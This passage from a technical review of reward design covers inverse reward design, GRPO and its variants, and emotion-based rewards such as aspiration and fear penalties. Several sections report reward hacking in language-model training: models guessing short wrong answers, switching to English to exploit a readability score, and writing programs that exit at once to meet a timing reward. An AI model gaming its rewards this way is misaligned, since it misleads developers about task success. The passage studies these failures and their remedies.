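Simulations without people also showed that how rewards rank depends on the learning algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed during training. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced a ranking almost unrelated to the original, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. When they compared algorithms using 107 rewards that the experts had written, the correlations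 ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

With one of these rewards, an agent trained with DDQN stayed fed for 46 steps per episode, and one trained with A2C for almost none. This was the most extreme difference among many comparisons. In 30 further runs it shrank but was still large, at about 28 steps against 3. The plain score was the best of the 107 rewards for two of the four algorithms.

These results all come from a single small task with a known score, but they still weaken any comparison of algorithms that uses a reward tuned for one of them. Booth and colleagues recommend that designers write the reward twice, once to define the task and once as an adjustable setting that helps the algorithm learn. The same precaution would help in testing emotion-modulated rewards, since a designer who tunes the emotional terms to one algorithm may mistake good tuning for a benefit of emotion.

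### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent treat its written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The agent infers which intended objectives would have led a reasonable designer to write that reward for that training environment. This might work better than taking the reward literally if experts often write rewards that work only in the situations they had in mind.

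"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer tests it on maps with dirt and grass, and doesn't consider lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may later drive through lava, because nothing in the reward discourages it. A robot that uses inverse reward design takes into account that the test maps had no lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the designer's choice is no evidence that lava is safe.

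The same reasoning would apply to weights that change with an emotional state. If a robot's fear never rose during testing, its behaviour could satisfy the designer even if the weights for high fear were wrong.

To turn this into a calculation, let $w^*$ be the weights that express the intended objective, $\tilde w$ the weights that the designer wrote, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. Let $\phi$ list how much of each feature a route contains, such as the number of grass squares. The method assumes that

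$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*} \cdot \phi\,]\big),$$

where the expectation is over the routes that a robot would take in the training environment if it followed $\tilde w$. Designers are thus more likely to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in training, and $\beta$ sets how reliable they are. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each possible $w^*$, given what the designer wrote.

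The exact calculation is usually too large, because the robot would have to work out its behaviour under every reward the designer might have written. One approximation is to find the best behaviour for the written reward in the training environment and treat it as if the designer had demonstrated it $\beta$ times. Inverse reinforcement learning, an existing method, can then infer a reward from these demonstrations.

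The robot also needs a cautious way to use the result. If it assigns equal probability to weights of −20, 0 and +20 for a lava square, the average is 0, and a robot that plans by the average drives straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst of the likely weights instead, so it takes a detour of a few steps rather than risk losing 20 on each lava square.

The method was tested on simulated maps with no lava in training and 5 percent lava afterwards. In the easier tests, the robot had a sensor reading for each type of ground, and it reliably avoided the lava. It also handled a simple kind of reward hacking, in which two sensors' readings had always matched during training, but one sensor now gave the same reading for lava as for the target. Since the written reward could have been based on either sensor, the robot went to a target that both sensors detected.

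In harder tests, the robot had only 50 raw measurements for each square and no category for lava, but it still entered lava less often than a robot that followed the reward as written. Results were worse when the designer's reward depended on a program that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the program sometimes labelled lava as a target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that planning for the worst case makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including a pot of gold. They suggest that the robot should ask the designer when it is unsure. Their method also assumes that the intended objective is close to some weighted sum of the features the robot can measure. The inference requires solving a planning problem, which limited the experiments to small grids.

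The method depends most on the designer having written a reward that works in the training environment. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for treating rewards as evidence, and many of their experts' rewards did work in some layouts and fail in others. But five of the 30 failed even in the easiest layouts, usually because the experts systematically rated states one at a time, a habit that the method's simple model of human error does not include. If the robot received the reward that makes drinking forever the best policy, it would treat endless drinking as a demonstration of what the designer wanted.

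## How the training algorithm changes the balance between rewards

A designer can choose sensible rewards and weights and still get the wrong balance, because the training algorithm also affects how much each reward counts. This matters particularly for language models, since developers often train them on several rewards at once, such as rewards for correct answers, brevity and the right format.

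### Comparing answers within a group

Many of these developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often between 4 and 16, and a program adds up the rewards for each answer. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average total from each answer's total and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation:

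$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the total reward for answer $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model writes four translations of a sentence. Their accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and their readability scores have one of 1.0. (The last column belongs to a method described below.)

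| Translation | Accuracy | Readability | Total | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage if each reward is normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 3 | 3.8 | +1.09 | +2 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | −0.90 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 3 | 3.6 | +0.90 | 0 |
| D | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | −1.09 | −2 |

Translation C is less accurate than B, but training makes C more likely and B less likely. Doubling the weight on accuracy would leave the four translations in the same order. The designer would need a weight of 10 on accuracy to make the two rewards count equally.

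*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for very large groups. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between any one reward and the advantage is $\sigma_i/\sigma$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ is that of the total. In the example, this gives 0.10 for accuracy and 0.995 for readability. Dividing by the standard deviation does not cause the imbalance, because it rescales every total in the group by the same factor. The paper derives the same result for Dr. GRPO, a variant without this division.

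In GRPO, only differences in reward within a group of answers affect training. If every answer in the group earns the same reward for politeness, that reward has no effect, whatever its weight. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives a short proof that a constant reward drops out of the advantage. Some emotion-modulated rewards also have no effect on the advantage. If a simulated mood doubled all the rewards for a group of answers, the standard deviation would double too, and the advantages would not change. The mood would matter only if it varied from answer to answer or changed some rewards more than others.

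### Normalising each reward separately

To fix this, Ichihara and colleagues propose MO-GRPO, which subtracts each reward's mean and divides by its standard deviation before adding the rewards together. Translations B and C in the table then have the same advantage. With $K$ uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with the advantage is $1/\sqrt{K}$, or 0.71 when there are two.

The first test of MO-GRPO was an artificial problem where an agent chooses among 50 options. Each choice returned three rewards with random noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. MO-GRPO found a good option faster than GRPO or Dr. GRPO, which learned slowly or not at all from the less noisy rewards. This shows that a noisy reward can hinder learning from a more precise one. The test doesn't show one goal displacing another, because all three rewards favoured the same option on average.

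Ichihara's team trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. With GRPO, a small Llama model raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It had begun to answer in simple English instead of Japanese, which the readability formula scored highly. A language model judge preferred its output to the untrained model's only 36 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent after training with MO-GRPO. Sampling more answers per prompt did not help GRPO, since going from two answers to six in a different model raised readability further and lowered accuracy.

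In translation into Chinese, 69 percent of the Llama model's outputs after GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 15 percent before training and 6 percent after MO-GRPO. When Ichihara's team added to the reward a large penalty for text in the wrong language, the share of GRPO outputs not in Chinese fell to about 1 percent. The judge then preferred the GRPO model's output 71.5 percent of the time, close to the 74 percent for MO-GRPO. Most of the harm therefore depended on a loophole in the readability score. MO-GRPO's separate normalisation kept the model from exploiting this loophole but left it in the score.

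Their third test, on following instructions, is less clearly a success. One reward came from a model that tends to score long answers higher, and the other was higher for answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised the first reward but lowered the second, while MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues consider MO-GRPO's result the right one when two important rewards conflict, although a designer might also say that the training achieved very little.

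*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, reaches nearly the same method through a different argument. It points out that GRPO discards information. If one of two answers earns nothing and the other earns one reward out of two, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the better answer earns both rewards, the advantages are still −0.71 and +0.71. Normalising each reward separately changes the advantages in this second case to −1.41 and +1.41, so the model learns more from the better answer. GDPO then normalises the summed advantages again over the whole batch of prompts, which keeps the updates from growing as designers add rewards.

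Liu and colleagues wrongly claim that GDPO would give non-zero advantages in one of their examples, where two of three answers are correct but long and the third is short but wrong. Each answer earns exactly one reward, so the totals are equal and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. GDPO's advantages are also zero if the rewards have equal weights, because whenever every answer earns exactly one of two rewards, the normalised scores for one reward are the negatives of the scores for the other.

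In practice, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call software tools, average accuracy over five runs was 32.8 percent with GDPO and 30.2 percent with GRPO, and the model used the right format more often with GDPO. In mathematics, Liu's team rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). On AIME competition problems, a small DeepSeek model scored 29.4 percent after GDPO and 23.1 percent after GRPO. It had scored 29.8 percent before this training, and the two larger models also ended below their starting AIME accuracy with both methods. Training did shorten the answers. The small model exceeded the limit on 92 percent of AIME answers before training and on 7 percent after GDPO.

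Under both GRPO and GDPO, the small model earned nearly the maximum reward for length within about 100 training steps, and its correctness fell at first. Correctness then recovered better under GDPO than under GRPO, where it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in separate normalisation. If seven of eight answers have the right format, the one that doesn't gets a normalised format score of −2.65. If only one of eight answers is correct, it gets a normalised correctness score of +2.65. A rare failure on a nearly perfect objective therefore counts as much as a rare success on a hard one. The paper's method multiplies each objective's weight by the fraction of its reward still to be gained, so if format averages 0.95 and correctness 0.3, the multipliers are 0.05 and 0.7. The method beat GDPO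 on correctness in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons, with one training run per configuration. It can waste training effort, because an objective with a low score keeps a large multiplier even if the model can't improve on it.

### An easy reward against a hard one

Rewards on the same scale can still differ in how hard they are to earn. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) studies what happens when the task reward (called the "primary reward" in the paper), such as correctness, is harder to earn than an auxiliary reward, such as brevity.

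In their mathematical model, each reward is either 0 or 1, and the language model can respond to a prompt in three ways. A short guess is always brief, and is correct with probability $\eta$. A careful solution is both correct and brief with the same probability $\eta$. Otherwise it is too long, and then it is correct with probability $\rho$. The third kind of response earns nothing. If training adds the two rewards, the short guess has the higher average total, by

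$$(1+\eta) - \big(2\eta + (1-\eta)\rho\big) = (1-\eta)(1-\rho).$$

If $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\rho$ is 0.9, the guess earns an average reward of 1.10 and the careful solution earns 1.01, even though the careful solution is correct 91 percent of the time and the guess only 10 percent.

Li and colleagues prove that under GRPO the probability of the short guess goes to 1 whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, even if the model starts out much more likely to produce careful solutions. This holds for every symmetric way of combining the two rewards (one where swapping them doesn't change the total), as long as the total is higher with one reward than with none and at least as high with both as with one. The drift can be slow to appear. In one calculation, careful solutions became more common at first, and guesses took over later.

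The failure in this theorem comes from the designer's choice to add the rewards with equal weights, not from the algorithm. The guess earns more reward under that sum, and Li and colleagues show that an algorithm following the average reward exactly would also end up guessing. GRPO makes the problem worse by weakening the obvious correction, which is to give brevity a smaller weight.

To see whether real models behave this way, Li's team trained several on mathematics and programming. In the mathematics tasks, they rewarded correctness along with either answers under 200 tokens or negative final answers. The reward for negative answers was deliberately flawed, since only about 5 percent of the problems had them. One programming task rewarded programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters,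 mainly as pass@4, the chance that at least one of four answers is correct.

| Training | Brevity: pass@4 | Brevity: average tokens | Negative answers: pass@4 | 3-millisecond programs: pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.459 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 0.593 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 0.108 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 auxiliary | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | not tested |
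| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 | 0.123 |
| Auxiliary reward only if correct | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 0.585 |

With the equal sum and the brevity reward, the models stopped reasoning and wrote only an answer with a guessed number. A smaller model, asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, used eight tokens to answer 1, but the correct answer is 4. With the reward for negative answers, almost every final answer was negative. In the 3-millisecond task, more than 90 percent of the programs exited at once, for example by printing a constant without reading the input.

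For the brevity figures, Li's team cut off responses at 512 tokens. The untrained model averaged 497, so it probably hit the limit on most problems before reaching an answer. That would explain how a model that merely guessed could score higher. Correctness-only training is a fairer comparison, and it shows a loss of about two-thirds.

A Kullback–Leibler penalty for moving away from the original model did not help. A weak penalty left the collapse almost unchanged, and one a hundred times stronger kept the model from learning much. Li's team did not try the chi-squared penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend.

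### Why separate normalisation does not stop the drift

MO-GRPO failed in these tests because correctness and the auxiliary reward were already on the same scale. Suppose that in a group of eight answers, five are short but wrong, one is correct but long, and two are neither short nor correct. GRPO gives each rewarded answer an advantage of 0.58, so the five short, wrong answers have a combined advantage of 2.89. MO-GRPO gives the correct answer 1.35, because correct answers are rare in the group, and each short, wrong answer only 0.40, but the five together still have 1.98. In the mathematical model, the combined advantage determines how fast each kind of answer becomes more likely, so the short, wrong answers still gain more than the correct one.

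Once no answers are both wrong and long, the rewards cancel out in the way that Liu and colleagues overlooked. Every answer is then either correct or short, but not both, so all the advantages are zero and training does not move the model back towards correctness.

The theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO. In Li and colleagues' calculations with groups of eight and $\rho$ at 0.9, MO-GRPO could keep a model on careful solutions if $\eta$ was above about 0.18 and the model already favoured them. They did not train models with GDPO, but its extra step multiplies all the advantages in a batch by the same factor, so it can't change which kind of answer gains more within a group. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes the related criticism that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly and that conflicting rewards can still interfere with each other.

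### Why a small weight can have full force

A designer who considers brevity less important than correctness would lower its weight, but this changes the advantages only in groups where some answers are correct and others are not. Suppose all eight answers to a hard question are wrong and four of them are short. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the short answers score 0.1 and the long ones 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.05. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the short answers an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. A weight of 0.001 gives the same advantages.

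*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same cancellation for a system that rewards answers for agreeing with the majority. When all the answers agree, they earn the same main reward, so the auxiliary reward alone determines the update, even if the shared answer is wrong. The cancellation is approximate because programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this has little effect because ordinary weights are far larger than the constant.

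Li and colleagues calculated how small the auxiliary weight would have to be if no answer could be both correct and short. When careful solutions succeed 90 percent of the time, any auxiliary weight smaller than the weight on correctness is safe. At 50 percent, it must be less than 0.52 or 0.29 times the weight on correctness, depending on where the model starts. At 30 percent, a model that starts out favouring short guesses ends up guessing even when the auxiliary weight is 0.001 times the weight on correctness. Training data mix easy and hard questions, so a single weight would have to be safe for the hardest of them.

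In the experiments, lowering the weight on the reward for negative answers delayed the collapse of Qwen3-1.7B. At every weight tried, from 0.1 to 0.5, the model still ended up giving nearly 100 percent negative answers and getting about 2 to 3 percent of answers correct, compared with 31 percent when trained only on correctness. At a weight of 0.1, the larger Qwen3-4B did not collapse with the reward for negative answers, but it did with the reward for brevity. Liu and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem with their 4,000-token limit. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit, and only lowering it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

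Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would let the weights control the balance between the rewards again. In Li and colleagues' model, Dr. GRPO favours careful solutions whenever the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary one is below $\rho$, the rate at which careful solutions succeed. With an auxiliary weight of 0.1 and a primary weight of 0.9, only questions on which careful solutions succeed less than 11 percent of the time would still push the model towards guessing. Li's team ran Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, so their experiments don't show whether it would work with unequal ones. Removing the division may also cause other problems, since Liu and colleagues found that a tool-calling model trained without it never learned the required format.

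The same cancellation would weaken an emotional variable that works by lowering a reward's weight. If fear reduced the weight on curiosity to a tenth, a model trained with GRPO would still learn just as strongly from curiosity in every group of responses that scored equally on the other rewards.

### Paying the auxiliary reward only for correct answers

Li and colleagues' alternative is a gate. If $R_P$ is the primary reward and $R_A$ the auxiliary one, the training reward is

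$$R = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer earns 0 regardless of its length, a correct long answer earns 0.5 and a correct short answer earns 1. In the same mathematical model, they prove that GRPO now drives the probability of careful solutions to 1 for any positive $\lambda$, as long as careful solutions sometimes succeed and $\eta$ is below 1.

With the gate, Qwen3-4B reached a pass@4 of 0.581 on the brevity task, compared with 0.220 for the equal sum, and its answers were 44 percent shorter than after correctness-only training. In a programming task that rewarded running times under 60 milliseconds, the gate kept accuracy at the level of correctness-only training and cut the average running time from 486 to 434 milliseconds. One solution replaced a slow nested loop with a single pass through the data. Varying $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 4 had little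 effect on a smaller model's accuracy.

The gate must still give some reward for a correct answer that misses the auxiliary target. Li's team also tried a rule that rewarded only answers that were correct and met the target, and on the brevity task it collapsed to 0.219. Under that rule, a long correct solution gets no reward, so the easiest way to get one is to make short guesses that are occasionally right.

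Other researchers have adopted similar gates, some of them before Li's team. Liu and colleagues paid their length reward only for correct answers, which raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 percent with GDPO, above its starting point of 55.4. It exceeded the length limit more often, on 12.3 percent of answers instead of 0.2. *ETR* (2026) gives every wrong answer −1 and adds a bonus for efficient reasoning only to correct ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a softer gate for search agents that had been earning auxiliary rewards on wrong answers. If $F$ is the score for the answer, running from 0 to 1, the reward is

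$$R = F + F \cdot \operatorname{sigmoid}(F) \cdot (\text{auxiliary rewards}).$$

A half-right answer gets about 31 percent of the auxiliary rewards and a fully correct one about 73 percent. If some auxiliary terms are penalties, the designer also has to limit their size, because a correct answer with penalties totalling −2 would earn $1 - 0.73 \times 2 = -0.46$, less than the 0 for a wrong answer.

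Even a gate that works as intended can discourage correct answers. In a group with six short correct answers and two long correct ones, the long ones receive a below-average reward, so training makes them less likely. *GDEPO* (2026) proves more generally that a correct answer can have a negative advantage when auxiliary rewards are added to the total. In Li and colleagues' results, the gate and brevity reward lowered the share of single answers Qwen3-4B got right to 44 percent, from 50 percent with correctness alone. For Qwen3-1.7B, 39 percent of all answers were short and wrong even though such answers received no reward, apparently because the model had learned to be brief in general.

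### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers a single prompt with three kinds of response and rewards of 0 or 1, and it uses the average update, whereas updates in real training are random. It also establishes only where the process ends, not how long it takes. In one calculation with $\rho = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.8$, guesses took over after a million steps. Li's team trained its models for 500 steps, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem that the drift matters in practice.

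The theorem assumes equal credit for correctness and brevity, a choice that isn't always a mistake. If the designer values the two equally, the short guess is the better response in this model, and the drift is not a failure. The drift counts as reward hacking when, in the intended objective, $\rho$ times the weight on correctness exceeds the weight on brevity.

Results also depend on how compatible the two rewards are. Liu and colleagues' models kept most of their accuracy under a simple sum, perhaps because 4,000 tokens are enough for a full solution to many problems. In Li and colleagues' terms, $\eta$ would then be high and guessing would have little advantage. Li and colleagues' results with Llama models are consistent with this. With a limit of 128 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model still got more than half its answers right under the equal sum by reasoning within the limit. The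 gate gave 63 percent, at best slightly better, and correctness alone gave 77 percent. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 512-token target scored 58 percent with the sum, 66 percent with the gate and 71 percent with correctness alone. When the auxiliary reward was for negative answers, the Qwen model matched correctness-only training for most of the run and then fell to 4 percent.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024), an earlier study, compared seven formulas for combining scores on 12 principles, such as factuality and conciseness. The differences between the trained models were indistinguishable from noise. But the study tested the formulas only on a small GPT-2 model, with an older algorithm that does not compare answers within a group. The scores also came from models trained to compare whole answers, so a trivial answer probably couldn't earn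 full marks on one principle the way a nine-token guess earns the full brevity reward. Rewards for users' approval or for sounding empathetic could behave like either Williams's scores or the brevity reward, depending on how easily a model can earn them without helping.

The gate's guarantee depends on choosing the right primary reward, and gating on the wrong one is worse than using no gate. Suppose a designer mistakenly gates correctness on brevity, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$. A long correct answer then earns nothing. The short guess earns 0.55 on average and the careful solution 0.10, a far larger gap than under the plain sum, where they earn 1.10 and 1.01.

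Li's team chooses the primary reward with a test. They train a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and measure how far the copy's own answers have moved from what the original model would write. The reward that causes the least movement becomes the primary one, because they expect that shortcuts tend to be things the original model almost never does. Correctness caused the least movement every time, and the auxiliary rewards moved the models between 2.8 and 23 times as far. The test could still fail if the original model already used the shortcut often, or if every reward had a shortcut, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that little movement does not prove a reward matches the intended objective. Designers who already know which reward matters most, as Liu's team did, can skip the test.

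The gate is also designed for cases where one primary reward always comes first. Li and colleagues leave the case of several primary rewards to future work. Affect-modulated goal systems usually have several, and a change in hunger or fear is supposed to change which goal takes priority.

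## Adding comparison, threat and craving to the reward

Designers usually base the emotional terms in a reward on bodily needs or on appraisals, which rate the agent's situation. A need usually adds reward for a change, such as a rise in battery level, while an appraisal usually adds its current rating at every step. Moerland and colleagues suggest a probable reason for this difference, which is that designers assume appraisals do not satiate as hunger does.

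The circling and waiting robots described earlier exploited ratings of this second sort, but a robot can also exploit rewards for meeting its needs. Suppose a robot earns 3 for charging its battery from 4 to 7. If the designer doesn't also subtract 3 when the battery runs back down to 4, the robot can drain and recharge it forever, earning 3 each time. With the subtraction, the robot has little to gain from repeating the cycle.

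### Choosing the weights by results

A designer must also decide how much weight to give each emotional term. Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2011), in *Emotion-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turned four common appraisals into reward terms and searched for the weights that suited the task. This search should give little weight to an appraisal that distracts the agent from its task. Their design is one of the two noted earlier in which only the emotional agent had an estimate of its distance to the goal.

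In *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Sequeira, Melo and Paiva, 2016), the same researchers evolved the reward terms themselves. They began with a population of agents that hunted prey on a grid. Each agent had a different reward formula, built from quantities such as the number of visits to a state or the estimated distance to a goal. In each generation, the program kept the agents that caught the most prey and altered or recombined the formulas of the others.

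Five signals emerged: the expected task reward of an action, its long-term value, its advantage over the best alternative, the predictability of its result, and the novelty of the state (with a negative sign). Weighted sums of these signals also guided agents better than the task reward alone in larger worlds modelled on Pac-Man.

Sequeira and colleagues see the signals as corresponding to human appraisals, and take this as evidence that appraisal-like information is useful to a learning agent. The evidence that the signals are useful is stronger than the evidence that they relate to emotion. They were selected because they helped agents catch prey, but the researchers matched them to psychological categories afterwards, and expected reward and long-term value are standard quantities in reinforcement learning. The Pac-Man agents also needed a new search for weights, so the result supports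 reusing the signals but not any particular weighting of them.

### Comparing each reward with an aspiration

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether an agent could learn better by being hard to satisfy. They gave it the training reward

$$r_{\text{train}} = w_1 r + w_2\,\big(r - Q(s,a)\big) + w_3\,(r - \rho).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's current estimate of its action's value, and $\rho$ is an aspiration level set by the designer. Suppose the agent finds food worth 1 when its estimate is 0.8 and its aspiration level is 0.9. The task part is 1, the expectation part is 0.2 and the comparison part is 0.1. If the food is gone, the three parts are 0, −0.8 and −0.9.

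Their main test world was a seven-by-seven grid with walls, food near one corner and the agent's starting square near the opposite one. It also had two squares of poison, each with a reward of −1, and two sinkholes that were hard to leave. The best route to the food took about 12 steps. For each type of reward, Dubey and colleagues searched for the weights, aspiration and learning settings with which the agent collected the most task reward over 100 such worlds. The table shows the average task reward over the agent's whole life.

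| World | Steps in a life | Task reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 2,500 | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent starts again elsewhere after each meal | 12,500 | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 5,000 | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Larger grid, agent starts again after each meal | 12,500 | low | low | 103 | 130 |

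The comparison term helps by driving the agent away from places it has already tried. In a corridor of four squares with food at the far end, an agent with an aspiration of 0.95 gets a reward of −0.95 on every empty square. Its estimates for the squares it has visited become negative while its estimates for untried squares are still 0, so it keeps moving until it finds the food. An agent trained on the task reward alone rates every empty square at 0 and wanders at random.

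In the changing world, the benefit comes instead from lower value estimates. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that can eat at every step learns to value the food square at 100 under the task reward alone, 5 under comparison alone, and 1.04 under comparison with the expectation term added. When the food moves, the agent with the estimate of 100 takes a long time to give up on the square, while the others soon start searching.

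The comparison-only agent had an advantage in the search because it had an aspiration level to tune and the task-reward agent did not. Dubey and colleagues also reported results on the same worlds they used for tuning. These points are unlikely to explain gaps as large as those in the table. The task-reward agent's lack of an exploration bonus is a more important limitation. In a simpler test where agents chose repeatedly among ten options, an agent using a standard exploration rule earned 4,876, compared with 4,796 for the best comparison agent and 4,384 for the task-reward agent.

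### Two terms with different side effects

A fixed aspiration subtracts the same amount from the reward at every step. In a world that never ends, this lowers the return of every policy equally, so the best policy stays the same. The subtraction is potential-based shaping with a constant potential of $\rho/(1-\gamma)$. By Wiewiora's result, the comparison-only agent learns exactly as if it received only the task reward and started with every value estimate at $\rho/(1-\gamma)$. With an aspiration of 0.9 and a discount factor of 0.99, that starting value is 90. Dubey and colleagues report that they could not reduce comparison to high starting estimates, but for this agent a suitable starting value has the same effect.

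The argument fails if episodes can end. Suppose that eating food 12 steps away ends the episode with a reward of 1, while eating poison two steps away ends it with a reward of −1. With an aspiration of 0.9, the discounted total is about −9.3 for going to the food and −2.8 for going to the poison. The agent does best to eat the poison because the episode then ends sooner, with fewer rewards below the aspiration.

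The expectation term can change the best policy even in a world without end. Once the estimates settle, each must satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')}{1 + w_2},$$

where $R$ stands for the rest of the training reward. (This is for moves with a certain outcome.) Dividing by $1+w_2$ has the same effect on the agent's choices as lowering the discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\gamma/(1+w_2)$. The best expectation-only agent in the changing world had $w_2 = 0.9$, which turns a discount factor of 0.99 into 0.52. Such an agent would prefer a reward of 1 now to a reward of 5 five steps later, since $5 \times 0.52^5$ is only about 0.19. Dubey's grids had just one source of food at a time, so they could not reveal this cost.

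### Aspirations that are too low or too high

An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 gets a training reward of 0.1 on every empty square. It learns to rate familiar squares above untried ones, which it still rates at 0, so it will probably never find the food. This is a failure to explore, not reward hacking in the strict sense, because finding the food would also raise its training reward, to 1.1 per step. But a designer who saw only steady positive rewards could easily think the agent was succeeding.

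An aspiration that is too high makes every place look bad and can leave the agent with a poor policy. The best aspiration depends heavily on the world. It was 0.9 when the agent could stay at the food and 0.05 when it had to start again after each meal. The successful agents in those two worlds averaged 0.84 and 0.06 per step, so a good aspiration seems to be close to what a competent agent can earn, which designers rarely know before they have trained one.

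On the larger grid, comparison-only agents began to avoid the food because each meal sent them back to a starting square with no food. The reward there was disappointing each time, so their value estimates for those squares kept falling. In a simplified version of this world, an agent standing next to the food took three steps to reach it instead of one.

Adding the expectation term reduced the aversion and raised the average from 132 to 145. If the agent expects a very bad result and gets 0, the difference is positive, which stops the estimate from falling too far. Lowering the aspiration by 10 percent halfway through the agent's life also raised the average to 145.

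In the four-square corridor, the aversion was temporary. The agent had a good policy at step 40, a bad one at steps 60 and 80, and a good one again at step 100. This fits the argument that a fixed aspiration leaves the best policy unchanged and only disrupts learning along the way. An agent that has to act while it learns may still do badly for much of its lifetime.

Dubey and colleagues found a different problem when the ten options were nearly equal. The best gave an average reward of 1, and the others between 0.87 and 0.97. Comparison didn't improve performance. The agent with a fixed aspiration totaled 4,786, and the agent trained on the task reward alone totaled 4,792. The aspiration was 3.5, so the agent fell about 2.5 short on a typical choice. If its training reward represents happiness, as Dubey and colleagues suggest for the sake of argument, comparison made the agent miserable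 without helping it do the task.

When the value of each option drifted continually, an agent with a fixed aspiration scored lower than one with none (30,880 against 32,220). An agent whose aspiration began at 1.5 and rose by 0.005 at each step scored 34,609. By the end of 5,000 steps, its aspiration had reached 26.5, and the training reward had kept falling while the task reward rose. But the best schedule on the large grid lowered the aspiration, so neither raising nor lowering it is a safe general rule.

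### A penalty for approaching danger

Besides using comparison to push an agent toward better outcomes, designers can use fear to keep it away from bad ones. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) introduces a fear penalty for agents that forget their worst mistakes. The agent's neural network learns from recent experience. Once the agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, examples of it disappear from that experience, the network's estimates drift, and the agent repeats the mistake.

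They demonstrate this with a player on a hill. The reward at each step equals the player's height, and the highest point is next to a drop. A standard agent quickly learns to stop short of the edge. With further training, it learns to climb wherever it is, and it falls. A larger penalty for falling does not prevent this, because the agent forgets the penalty too.

Lipton and colleagues therefore train a second network, the fear model, on a permanent store of dangerous states. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the program labels the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. The number of states it labels as dangerous is the fear radius. The fear model learns to give each state a score $F$ between 0 and 1, and the training reward for moving to state $s'$ becomes

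$$r_{\text{train}} = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda F(s').$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear. On the hill, with a radius of 5, agents with this penalty stopped falling within 14 runs.

The agent never gets the penalty back, so the penalty is not potential-based and can change which policy is best. Lipton and colleagues prove that if task rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for the task spends at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its time in danger, and the fear model is accurate, then the policy that is best under the fearful reward loses at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ of task reward per step. The best policy for the task incurs at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ per step in fear penalties, so its score under the fearful reward is at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ below its task reward. The best policy under the fearful reward scores at least as high, and its task reward is at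 least as high as its score because penalties can only lower the score.

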